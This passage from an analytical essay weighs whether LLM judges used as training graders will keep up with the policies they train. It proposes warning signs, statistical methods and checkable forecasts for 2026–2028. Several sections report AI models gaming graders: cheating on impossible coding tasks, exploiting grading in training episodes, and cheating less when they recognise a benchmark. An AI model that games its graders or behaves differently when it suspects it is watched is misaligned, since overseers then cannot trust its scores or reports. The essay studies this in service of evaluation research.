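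In the model, finding an error in the judge ruins a run, but in real training a developer who notices the error can stop, repair the judge and continue. Developers also control part of g, since a shorter run tries fewer types of answer, though it also yields less improvement. Nobody has published measurements of both rates for the same series of models.

### Positions between the two forecasts

Many people who write about this expect AI to improve quickly but unevenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the Princeton experiment on open-ended research. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, which is possible because the gap can grow while both kinds of skill improve. Their view resembles the stall forecast,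 but they don't say that open-ended skill will stop improving or that graders are the cause.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, graders would improve a lot where running an experiment answers the question, but much less where someone first needs a good idea.

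Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much closer to the widening side. He reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with no visible bottleneck. This is evidence against a general slowdown in AI. It is weaker evidence about graders, because the estimate relies on a capabilities index, and models could advance quickly on such an index even if graders of strategy or taste did not improve.

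In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) instead attribute the unevenness to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking, remembering particular events and learning throughout life. If they are right, a better grader might help less than either forecast assumes, because it scores only what the model produces. But if a grader could reliably recognise the results of these functions, its rewards might still lead a model to develop them. The proposal needs testing.

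### Six questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to these questions:

| Question | If yes | If no | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do judges lose errors faster than policies find them? | Trainable tasks keep increasing | They stop increasing, even if judges do better on every benchmark | No clear lean |
| Does a repaired judge withstand as much further training as the one before? | Developers can keep going by making repairs | Each repair gains less | Leans slightly to yes, from small models |
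| Can developers reward qualities that no rubric lists? | Incomplete rubrics matter little | Policies neglect whatever is missing | Leans slightly to yes, from short runs |
| Can a judge catch errors that the policy shares? | A developer can grade its best model with its own models | It needs information from outside | Leans moderately to no |
| Can real outcomes replace expert opinion? | Judges can become better than experts, and developers can show it | Training inherits the experts' mistakes | Strongly yes for quick experiments, strongly no for slow or unrepeatable decisions |
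| Is a missing grader the main reason models are weak at open-ended work? | Either forecast matters a great deal | Better graders would help only a little | Leans slightly to no |

The slight lean on repairs comes mostly from methods that change criteria during training. In Motwani and colleagues' runs, changing the criteria kept automated scores rising for more than 1,000 steps, while scores under a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. But they planned the changes in advance and made them once per model, so nobody knows whether a tenth round of repairs would help as much as the first. Evidence that developers can reward unlisted qualities comes from training with preference models and from rubrics fitted to expert prose. In both cases, a model trained for longer might have exploited the new signal.

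There is moderate evidence that errors shared between graders and the models they grade are a problem. Judges preferred AI-written sections to published ones, models learned to fool judges stronger than the ones they were trained against, and agents wrote tests that repeated their own mistakes. However, training a model with a copy of itself as the judge did improve its fiction. No study has separated the effect of lacking a grader well from the other obstacles in open-ended work.

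The answers also depend on one another. If judges and policies share even a few lasting blind spots, the race model implies that a growing search will eventually find them, however fast other errors disappear. Grading by real outcomes can avoid this problem, because whether an experiment fails doesn't depend on the models' judgments. The case for a stall is therefore strongest where blind spots are shared and outcomes are slow, while the case for widening is strongest where outcomes are quick or anyone can confirm an error once it is found.

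### A mixed outcome

Kinds of work differ in these respects, so each forecast could prove right for some kinds and not others. Wei predicts "a jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks.

The range of trainable tasks would keep widening in written proofs, software, routine customer service and short experiments, because a judge can run something, look something up or point to a specific mistake, and developers can use better models to check more. It would stall in business strategy and the choice of research projects, because the results arrive late and the experts disagree. In medical advice, it would widen for only some tasks. Judges could keep getting better at spotting a wrong dose or a missed danger sign but remain poor at judging whether an anxious patient needs reassurance or a scan.

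The division would also exist within single jobs, such as the market-research report. Faultless sources and arithmetic might even make an unreliable recommendation more dangerous, because a client who finds every figure correct has good reason to trust the author and may trust the advice too.

Work inside AI companies may already show some of this unevenness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success in practice and on benchmarks. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier. Messiness includes more than difficulty in grading, so the figures don't show how much of the gap better graders would close.

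Tasks could also move from one group to the other, for example if judges become able to rerun a paper's experiments. But if developers invest in tasks where graders already work, the remaining tasks will fall further behind, partly because nobody has paid for the experts, records and long trials that better graders would need.

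## Early signs that judges are keeping up or falling behind

If judges start to fall behind, the models they train may take months to show it. A useful early sign therefore has to appear in the grading before it appears in what models can do. It should be expensive to game, which rules out the training score, and outsiders should be able to measure it. No single measurement does well on all three counts, but six together cover most of the ground:

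| Sign | Favours widening | Favours a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Score against expert preference | Experts keep preferring later versions while the score rises | The score rises but experts stop preferring later versions |
| Rejected credits | The share stays flat during a run and falls with newer judges | The share climbs by 10 points or more, even with newer judges |
| Verdicts with and without the rubric | The trained model wins both ways | It wins only when judges see the rubric |
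| Agreement relative to experts | Rises in strategy as well as in medicine | Rises only where answers are easy to check |
| Agreement on optimised answers | Stays within 5 points of agreement on ordinary ones | Falls while agreement on ordinary ones rises |
| Judge lifetime | Each new judge supports at least as much improvement as the last | Each new judge supports less |

A bad result from one training run is consistent with both forecasts, since nearly everyone expects policies to exploit their judges eventually. The trend across several generations of judges and policies is more informative.

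### Signs inside a training run

To compare the score with expert preference, a developer saves the policy at regular intervals and has each version answer the same unseen prompts. Blinded experts then compare each version's answers with the previous version's. If they prefer the newer version 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split. At 45 minutes per comparison and $170 an hour, this costs about $100,000 per interval.

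The main cause of a false alarm is that both versions may be so good that experts can't tell them apart. The developer can check for this by mixing in pairs where one answer has a planted flaw. If the experts miss those flaws too, the problem is with the test rather than the judge.

The share of new credits that a stronger panel rejects is the exploitation rate from the Scale AI experiment. A 10-point rise is a reasonable threshold because the rate rose by more than that in both weak-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues and in neither strong-judge run.

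The exploitation rate can also climb because the policy has run out of real improvements. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this problem by measuring the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. This fraction rises only if wrong credits accumulate. If the exploitation rate rises while the overclaim fraction stays flat, the policy has probably learned all it can from the rubric.

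A developer can repeat the before-and-after comparison from the Scale AI experiment, using verdicts with and without the rubric. A difference between the two could be a false alarm, because judges without a rubric may prefer short or fluent answers for reasons that experts don't share. Having experts compare a few hundred of the same pairs would show which verdicts deserve more trust.

### Signs that need expert verdicts

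A simple ratio puts judges in different fields on the same scale, however much the experts in each field agree with one another:

```
relative agreement = ( A_judge − A_chance ) / ( A_experts − A_chance )
```

In this ratio, A_judge is how often the judge agrees with an expert, A_experts is how often two experts agree, and A_chance is the agreement expected from guessing. The ratio is about 0.76 for GDPval's automated grader and 0.37 for the best model on TASTE. Other projects use stricter tests. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like only if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. When *DeepSurvey* (2026) replaced one member of a human panel with a model, the panel's kappa fell only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.640.

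This sign can give a false reading when researchers compare a judge with the experts' average but compare the experts only with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of any two of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. The judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was much higher, but averaging removes a lot of noise, which makes the target easier to match. The expected correlation between one more expert and the average of k others is:

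```
r_avg = r · √( k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · r ) )
```

With r = 0.158 and k = 16, this gives 0.34. A judge would have to score above 0.34, not just above 0.158, to do better than a typical expert.

To measure agreement on optimised answers, experts mark two sets of answers to the same prompts, one written before the model was trained against the judge and one written after. Outsiders who can't train the model can instead have it write 64 answers to each prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest, though this optimises less strongly against the judge than training does.

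Optimised answers are often closer in quality, so agreement may fall simply because they are harder to compare. Suppose a judge's agreement with experts falls from 80% to 68%, while the experts' agreement with each other falls from 85% to 74%. The judge has lost 12 points, but its relative agreement has fallen only from 0.86 to 0.75. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, found this pattern with prompts it calls covert, where agreement was lowest both between people and between people and judges.

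A judge's lifetime is how much a policy improves by training with it before experts stop preferring the newer versions. It can be measured by how often experts prefer the policy at its peak to the policy before training with that judge. This win rate is a better measure than the number of training steps, because larger policies can learn more per step. If successive judges produce win rates of 65%, 60% and 56%, their lifetimes are shrinking.

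Developers also replace judges for other reasons, such as price or a provider withdrawing the model, and these replacements would look like short lifetimes. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends locking the judge's version, fully revalidating it after every update, and starting a formal review if people overrule more than a set share of its verdicts, such as 15%. With rules like these, developers would have a record of why they replaced each judge.

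### How many comparisons it takes

Researchers seldom justify the number of expert ratings they use to validate a judge, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). The 95% margin of error for a score p on n independent pairs is:

```
margin = 1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

A score of 60% on TASTE's 92 pairs has a margin of error of 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points would take 1,024 pairs, about 11 times as many. The human score has a margin of 9 points, because Baig and colleagues could check it on only 85 pairs. The gap between the best model and the researchers is 17 points, with a combined margin of 13.

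Even these margins are too narrow, because they assume the pairs are independent and many of TASTE's pairs share a proposal. One proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs before the team limited how often a proposal could appear, so a judge that misread it could have gotten nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Larger sets are possible. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. That is enough proposals for a margin of error of about 3 points, but the benchmark tests whether a method is sound, not whether the project is worth doing.

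Detecting a change between two years takes more pairs than measuring a single score. The smallest change that a retest has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

```
change = 2.8 · √( d / n )
```

d is the share of pairs that only one of the two years' judges gets right. If both judges score around 60% and each year's test uses new pairs, 0.48 takes the place of d. If the test reuses the same pairs, d is usually smaller, because both judges find many of the same pairs easy. The last column assumes that it is 0.2.

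| Pairs | Detectable change, new pairs | Detectable change, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

If a model rose from 60% to 77% in a year, matching the researchers, a retest with 92 new pairs would miss the improvement nearly three times in ten. If judges improve by 3 points a year, a test with 1,000 new pairs would detect the improvement only after about two years.

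### Keeping the reference sound

Reusing pairs makes a test more sensitive, but only if the pairs stay out of training data. Baig and colleagues share TASTE only with AI safety researchers who ask for it. Test designers could also keep half the pairs each year and replace the rest. If models then improved much more on the old pairs than on the new ones, the old pairs would probably have leaked.

The experts should not be the people who wrote the rubric, since they would tend to look for what they had put in it. They also shouldn't know which version produced each answer or how the judge scored it. New experts may have different standards, so they should also mark some of the previous year's answers. When models compare answers, the order matters too. Swapping two proposals in TASTE changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the team averaged the results from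 both orders.

A reference panel should use models from different families, and someone should measure whether they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists correlation between judges' errors as one of four parts of a judge's reliability, along with accuracy, resistance to bias, and whether others can audit the procedure. Expert checks are still needed when the models agree. SciIntBench's two judges agreed on 96.3% of decisions, and the team also had three people label 1,000 responses, 200 for each kind of prompt.

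A judge can also be consistent without being useful. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) distinguishes a judge's behaviour on clones, where there is no real difference to find, from its usefulness on the target task. In one study of 102 rows, the results passed every clone test but met neither strict standard for usefulness.

Judges can also change without anyone intending it, for example when a provider updates a model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge repeatedly score an anchor set, which is a fixed group of answers with human labels. Because the set is fixed, only a change in the judge can alter its agreement with the labels. An anchor set can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, so a developer also needs expert labels on the policy's newest answers. If the judge's agreement with the labels falls on the new answers but not on the anchors,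 the policy has moved to answers that the judge grades less accurately.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* criticises the common practice of running a standard test at the 5% level every time new data arrives. Over 20 independent checks, this gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anytime-valid methods keep the overall error rate fixed however often someone checks.

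One such method also reduces the need for experts. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), model judges score everything and people check a random 5% to 15%. The error rate held even when the judges all failed on the same 8% of cases, because it depends on the random checks and not on the judges' accuracy. A worse judge only makes the estimate less precise. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, adding the judge's scores is worth having about 1.5 times as many human labels. At that rate, about 520 expert comparisons could replace 780. A policy that exploits the judge would lower the correlation and shrink the saving when the developer most needs it.

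### What developers publish

Developers publish more about how often finished models cheat than about how well their graders work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both monitoring during training and separate tests of reward hacking. In those tests, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card. Because the tests were separate from the training environments, these rates don't show how often the training graders gave undeserved credit.

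According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's June 2026 card, the model showed hidden awareness of the grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, and actively exploited the grading in 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. It warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

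Outside tests exist too, but they also measure behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A model's low cheating rate may partly reflect its ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a few days' work. Anthropic measures this kind of awareness, but cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that its card for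 Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The model's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% in about three hours, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes and that the new numbers were its best estimate. Anyone tracking a measure over the years should save dated copies and record which version of the test each number came from.

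None of these figures measures how closely a training judge agrees with experts, what share of its new credits a panel would reject, or how long it lasted. Outsiders can measure relative agreement and agreement on optimised answers for any judge they can pay to use. They can study whole training runs only with models they can train themselves, which are usually smaller than the leading ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called for benchmarks of reward models on tasks without a single verifiable answer, such as research advice. Only the leading companies can report how long their own judges last, and they could do so as win rates without revealing any rubrics or training data.

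## Predictions for 2026 to 2028 that can be checked

Hardly anyone has published a forecast about graders. Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. A model can get better at a task for reasons unrelated to its grader, so only some of these capability forecasts can be turned into tests of the widening and stall forecasts.

### Forecasts people have published

The clearest forecast about judges is for LMCA, which tests how closely models' ratings of arguments match experts' ratings. On 12 August 2026, Cooper and colleagues wrote that they "loosely estimate that LMCA will start saturating about a year from now". They didn't say what score would count as the start of saturation. They were too uncertain to give a date for ACCoRD, their test of consistency.

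Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that by the end of 2027, AI might improve mainly through experience in use and less through training before release. He gives no probability, and outsiders can't see how much of a model's improvement comes from each source. It would be easier to check whether, by the end of 2027, any developer sells a general-purpose model whose weights change after a user's work session.

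Toby Ord claims that fuzzier skills may level off at a lower point, but he gives no date or level, so nothing that happens by 2028 could refute the claim. In the essay he was answering, Anthropic says only that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, are much more specific. On 30 December 2025 they published dozens of claims with deadlines and probabilities, including these about work that is at least partly hard to check:

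| Claim | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | End of 2027 | 85% |
| AI works as a "drop-in" remote employee, completing projects of several weeks alone | End of 2027 | 65% |
| AI writes a high-quality script for a two-hour film from a short prompt | Early 2028 | 70% |
| AI runs a business with at least ten employees, over $10 million in yearly revenue and long-term partners | End of 2028 | 65% |
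| A major breakthrough lets AI keep learning from its mistakes over several weeks | End of 2028 | 80% |

The claim about legal briefs also appears in a bet announced a year earlier in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024). Gary Marcus is a sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their list of tasks includes turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, but also writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help. They agreed on odds of 10 to 1. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast is now very old.

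*My AI Predictions for 2027* is closer to the stall forecast. It predicts general agreement by 2027 that language models are reaching a plateau, and that AI "still can't tell novel funny jokes, write clever prose" or come up with great business ideas. At the other extreme, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

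### Claims that fell due in 2026

Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. It would count if AI beat expert forecasters who work without AI, or got a better Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from mid-2026, supports their prediction. It points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right means little unless we know how hard the questions were, so people and AI have to be compared with one another, as Metaculus does. The prediction has probably come true, but whether it meets the strict criteria isn't settled.

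This success is little evidence about judges, because the forecasts are scored against actual events. A developer can also train a model on questions whose answers are already known, as long as the model hasn't seen the answers. Geopolitical forecasting is a good example of real outcomes replacing expert opinion, but it doesn't help with strategies that nobody has tried.

The predictions about creative work are looser. One was that a model could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) with two hours of play, about as good as the worst ones that sell on the gaming platform Steam. For *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review, the author asked Sol and Fable to assess this prediction. Both models rated it as probably true already, citing games advertised as almost entirely made by AI. The author suspected that people had put more than one paragraph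 into those games, but thought a good general-purpose agent could pass. The standard was low, and the scoring relied partly on AI judges. A harder version of the prediction requires ten hours of play and a game that the author considers as good as an admired text adventure.

*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, including intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The post interprets this as the ability to do what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, which is much less than making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

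So far, the answer depends on the discipline. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics. Their test, SnyderBench, compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The forecast was right about mathematics, but it looks unlikely to hold for "most disciplines" by early 2027.

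Broad claims are hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

### Questions both forecasts answer alike

TasteVal's growth rate is one of the least useful things to predict here. If the leading models' compute multiplier kept doubling every three months for a year after Opus 5.5, it would grow from 2.3 to about 37. At the older rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would reach about 4. A multiplier of 37 would mean matching an expert's 40-hour result in just over an hour, so the test may need new tasks or a new baseline before the multiplier gets that high.

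Either result would matter a great deal for AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But they deliberately chose tasks that code can score quickly and with little noise, and fast progress on those tasks is consistent with the stall forecast.

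Legal briefs without invented cases have the same problem, since a judge can look up every case. So does converting proofs into a form a computer can check. Pulitzer-calibre books have the opposite problem. A model could improve at fiction for years under a good grader without winning a prize, so both forecasts are consistent with no model writing such a book by 2027.

An automated grader that matched professionals on GDPval's ordinary answers wouldn't show which forecast is right either. The grader was only about five points short of that in 2025, and one that closed the gap could still fail as soon as a model was trained against it. A model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee would also settle little, because it could have learned the skill through transfer or by imitating good work.

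### Ten questions to check

These questions come closer to separating the two forecasts. "Published" means someone has published that answer, even if they weren't writing about graders. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the argument for that forecast, but nobody has committed to it. One row uses *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models research literature frozen in 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026.

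| Question | Latest value | Deadline | Who could settle it | Widening | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model score at least 80 on LMCA? | At least 56, with a ceiling near 85 | End of 2027 | Epoch AI, from the public leaderboard | Yes (published) | No (inferred from Ord) |
| Does a model come within 5 points of researchers on a test like TASTE with at least 300 pairs? | 17 points behind, on 92 pairs | End of 2028 | Baig and colleagues, or another team with expert labels | Yes (published as a possibility) | No (inferred) |
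| On SnyderBench, does a model pick a better question than the published work at least half the time? | Models mostly fail | End of 2027 | Hall and Myers | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| On a new edition of *IdeaTaste*, do models come close to research communities in concrete approaches? | Far behind | End of 2028 | The benchmark's developers | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Do blinded experts prefer a model trained with rubrics and a strong judge to its starting version, in both medicine and business strategy? | In medicine, a panel of models without the rubric preferred the starting version on 78.4% of prompts | End of 2027 | Any team that can train a mid-sized model and hire experts | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
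| Does a strong judge's exploitation rate stay below 10% throughout a medical run? | 15% to 21% | End of 2027 | A repeat of the Scale AI experiment with newer models | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Does a grader of professional work match the experts' agreement with one another on answers optimised against it? | 66% against 71%, on ordinary answers | End of 2027 | Any team with access to the grader and experts | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
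| Do three successive judges each produce at least as high an expert win rate as the one before? | No published series | End of 2028 | A developer's own records | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Does a leading developer publish at least 300 blinded expert comparisons showing gains from judge-based rewards in a named field? | 38 judgments, from Meta's work on prose | End of 2027 | The developer's paper or system card | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
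| Do blinded professional readers rate a model's full screenplay as highly as scripts that studios have produced? | No such test | March 2028 | A team that hires script readers | Yes (published, 70%) | No (published, for clever prose) |

Cooper and colleagues plan to add benchmarks to their index, retire saturated ones and perhaps change the weights. The first question therefore uses the LMCA score alone, which should stay comparable from year to year. A score of 80 stands in for "start saturating", and the deadline is four months after their estimate. This question deserves less weight than most because LMCA's arguments are fixed.

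The fifth question is about medicine and strategy because easier versions have already been answered. Blinded experts preferred trained models' machine-learning plans and short stories to the starting models' versions, but both results are consistent with the stall forecast. Trained models' answers seemed to get worse in medicine, and strategy has the slowest outcomes. Experts should also compare the final model with a version saved halfway through training. If they preferred the final model to the starting one but not to the halfway one, the judge would have helped at first and then stopped tracking quality.

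The 10% threshold for the exploitation rate may be too strict, since any panel makes some mistakes. A team repeating the experiment should have experts check a sample of the rejected credits before counting the result as a no.

*IdeaTaste* rewards a model for proposing what researchers went on to do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. A high score would show that a model can predict where a field is going, which is only part of judging where it should go. Each edition of the benchmark also needs a new cut-off date, or the answers will be in newer models' training data.

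The screenplay question has published answers on both sides, but it is the least direct test of whether better graders widen the range of trainable tasks. Ren and Khoja ask for a script but compare it to a finished studio film, so the table uses a test with readers instead. If a model passed, its developer would still have to say whether it was trained with a judge, because imitating good scripts might be enough to pass.

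The person who settles a question should also fix the standard of success in advance. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* tested AI on its writer's own work and judged the output by whether he would use it in practice. That standard is demanding and easy to understand, but other people can't check his verdicts unless he records them without knowing which outputs came from a model.

### How far one answer should move the odds

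Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In terms of odds:

```
new odds of widening = old odds × P(answer | widening) / P(answer | stall)
```

Suppose someone starts at even odds between widening and stall, and thinks the question about blinded experts in medicine and strategy has an 80% chance of resolving yes if widening is right and a 40% chance if stall is right. These percentages are illustrative. A yes multiplies the odds of widening by 0.8/0.4, or 2, which raises its probability from 50% to 67%. A no multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, or one third, which lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

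A no would move the odds further than a yes because it would be more surprising. The 40% accounts for the chance that a single run succeeds even if progress later stops, for instance because the developer ends the run before the decline. A yes would move a reader who put widening at 80% to 89%, and one who put it at 30% to 46%.

The calculation assumes that one of the two forecasts must be right, but the cost of judges or a shortage of tasks could halt the expansion first. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% for widening, 40% for a stall and 20% for neither, and that a yes is 50% likely if neither forecast is right. A yes then raises the probability of widening to 55% and lowers the probability of a stall to 28% and of neither to 17%.

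Developers choose what to publish, so often there will be no public result. Suppose they publish half of their successes and a tenth of their failures. The chance of seeing no result is then 74% if the range of tasks stalls and 58% if it keeps widening, so silence lowers the probability of widening from 50% to 44%. If developers never ran the test because nobody paid for the experts, silence is no evidence either way.

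Most news should change the odds very little. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wants. This is weak evidence for a stall, because supporters of widening also expect models to exploit their graders for a time. If such a report is 70% likely when widening continues and 85% likely when it stalls, it lowers the probability of continued widening only from 50% to 45%. Mowshowitz was also describing how the model behaves in use, and he can't see which graders OpenAI trained it with.

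### Why related answers count for less

The answers to these questions would not be independent even if we knew which forecast was right, so their effects on the odds can't simply be multiplied. The first four questions all test how well models judge ideas or arguments, mostly on the same few leading models. One unusually strong model could produce a yes on all four within a month. If four answers were yes and each alone would double the odds, multiplying would wrongly give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for widening.

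For example, suppose each later question has a 75% chance of getting the same answer as the first because the same cause decides both. Otherwise, its answer is independent, with the original 80% chance of a yes under widening and 40% under stall. After one yes, the chance of a second is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 95%, under widening, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 85%, under stall. The second yes therefore multiplies the odds of widening over stall by only about 1.12.

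| Number of yes answers | Widening, if answers are independent | Widening, if they mostly share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% |
| 3 | 89% | 71% |
| 4 | 94% | 74% |

How closely the real questions are related is uncertain. In a discussion of TASTE, Baig and colleagues said it was unclear how far improvement on one hard-to-verify research benchmark carries over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger by now if this were easy. If they are right, a developer could train a model to do well on TASTE without changing its results on SnyderBench. The answers would then be less closely related, but a yes on TASTE would also be weaker evidence of progress on other tasks.

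Answers to questions from different groups provide more evidence together than answers to questions from the same group. LMCA tests a judge on fixed arguments, while the blinded physicians assess what training with a judge did to a model, so a yes on both would have fewer causes in common than two yeses on tests of research taste. They would still share some causes, because a generally better model would help with both. Recording the probability of each combination of answers before the first result arrives would make it harder to choose numbers that suit a favoured conclusion.

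Combining everything into one probability can also hide the most useful result, such as a large difference in how well judges do on two tasks. If models reached the ceiling on LMCA but stayed near chance on a larger version of TASTE, the two updates would roughly cancel out and leave the probability of widening near 50%.
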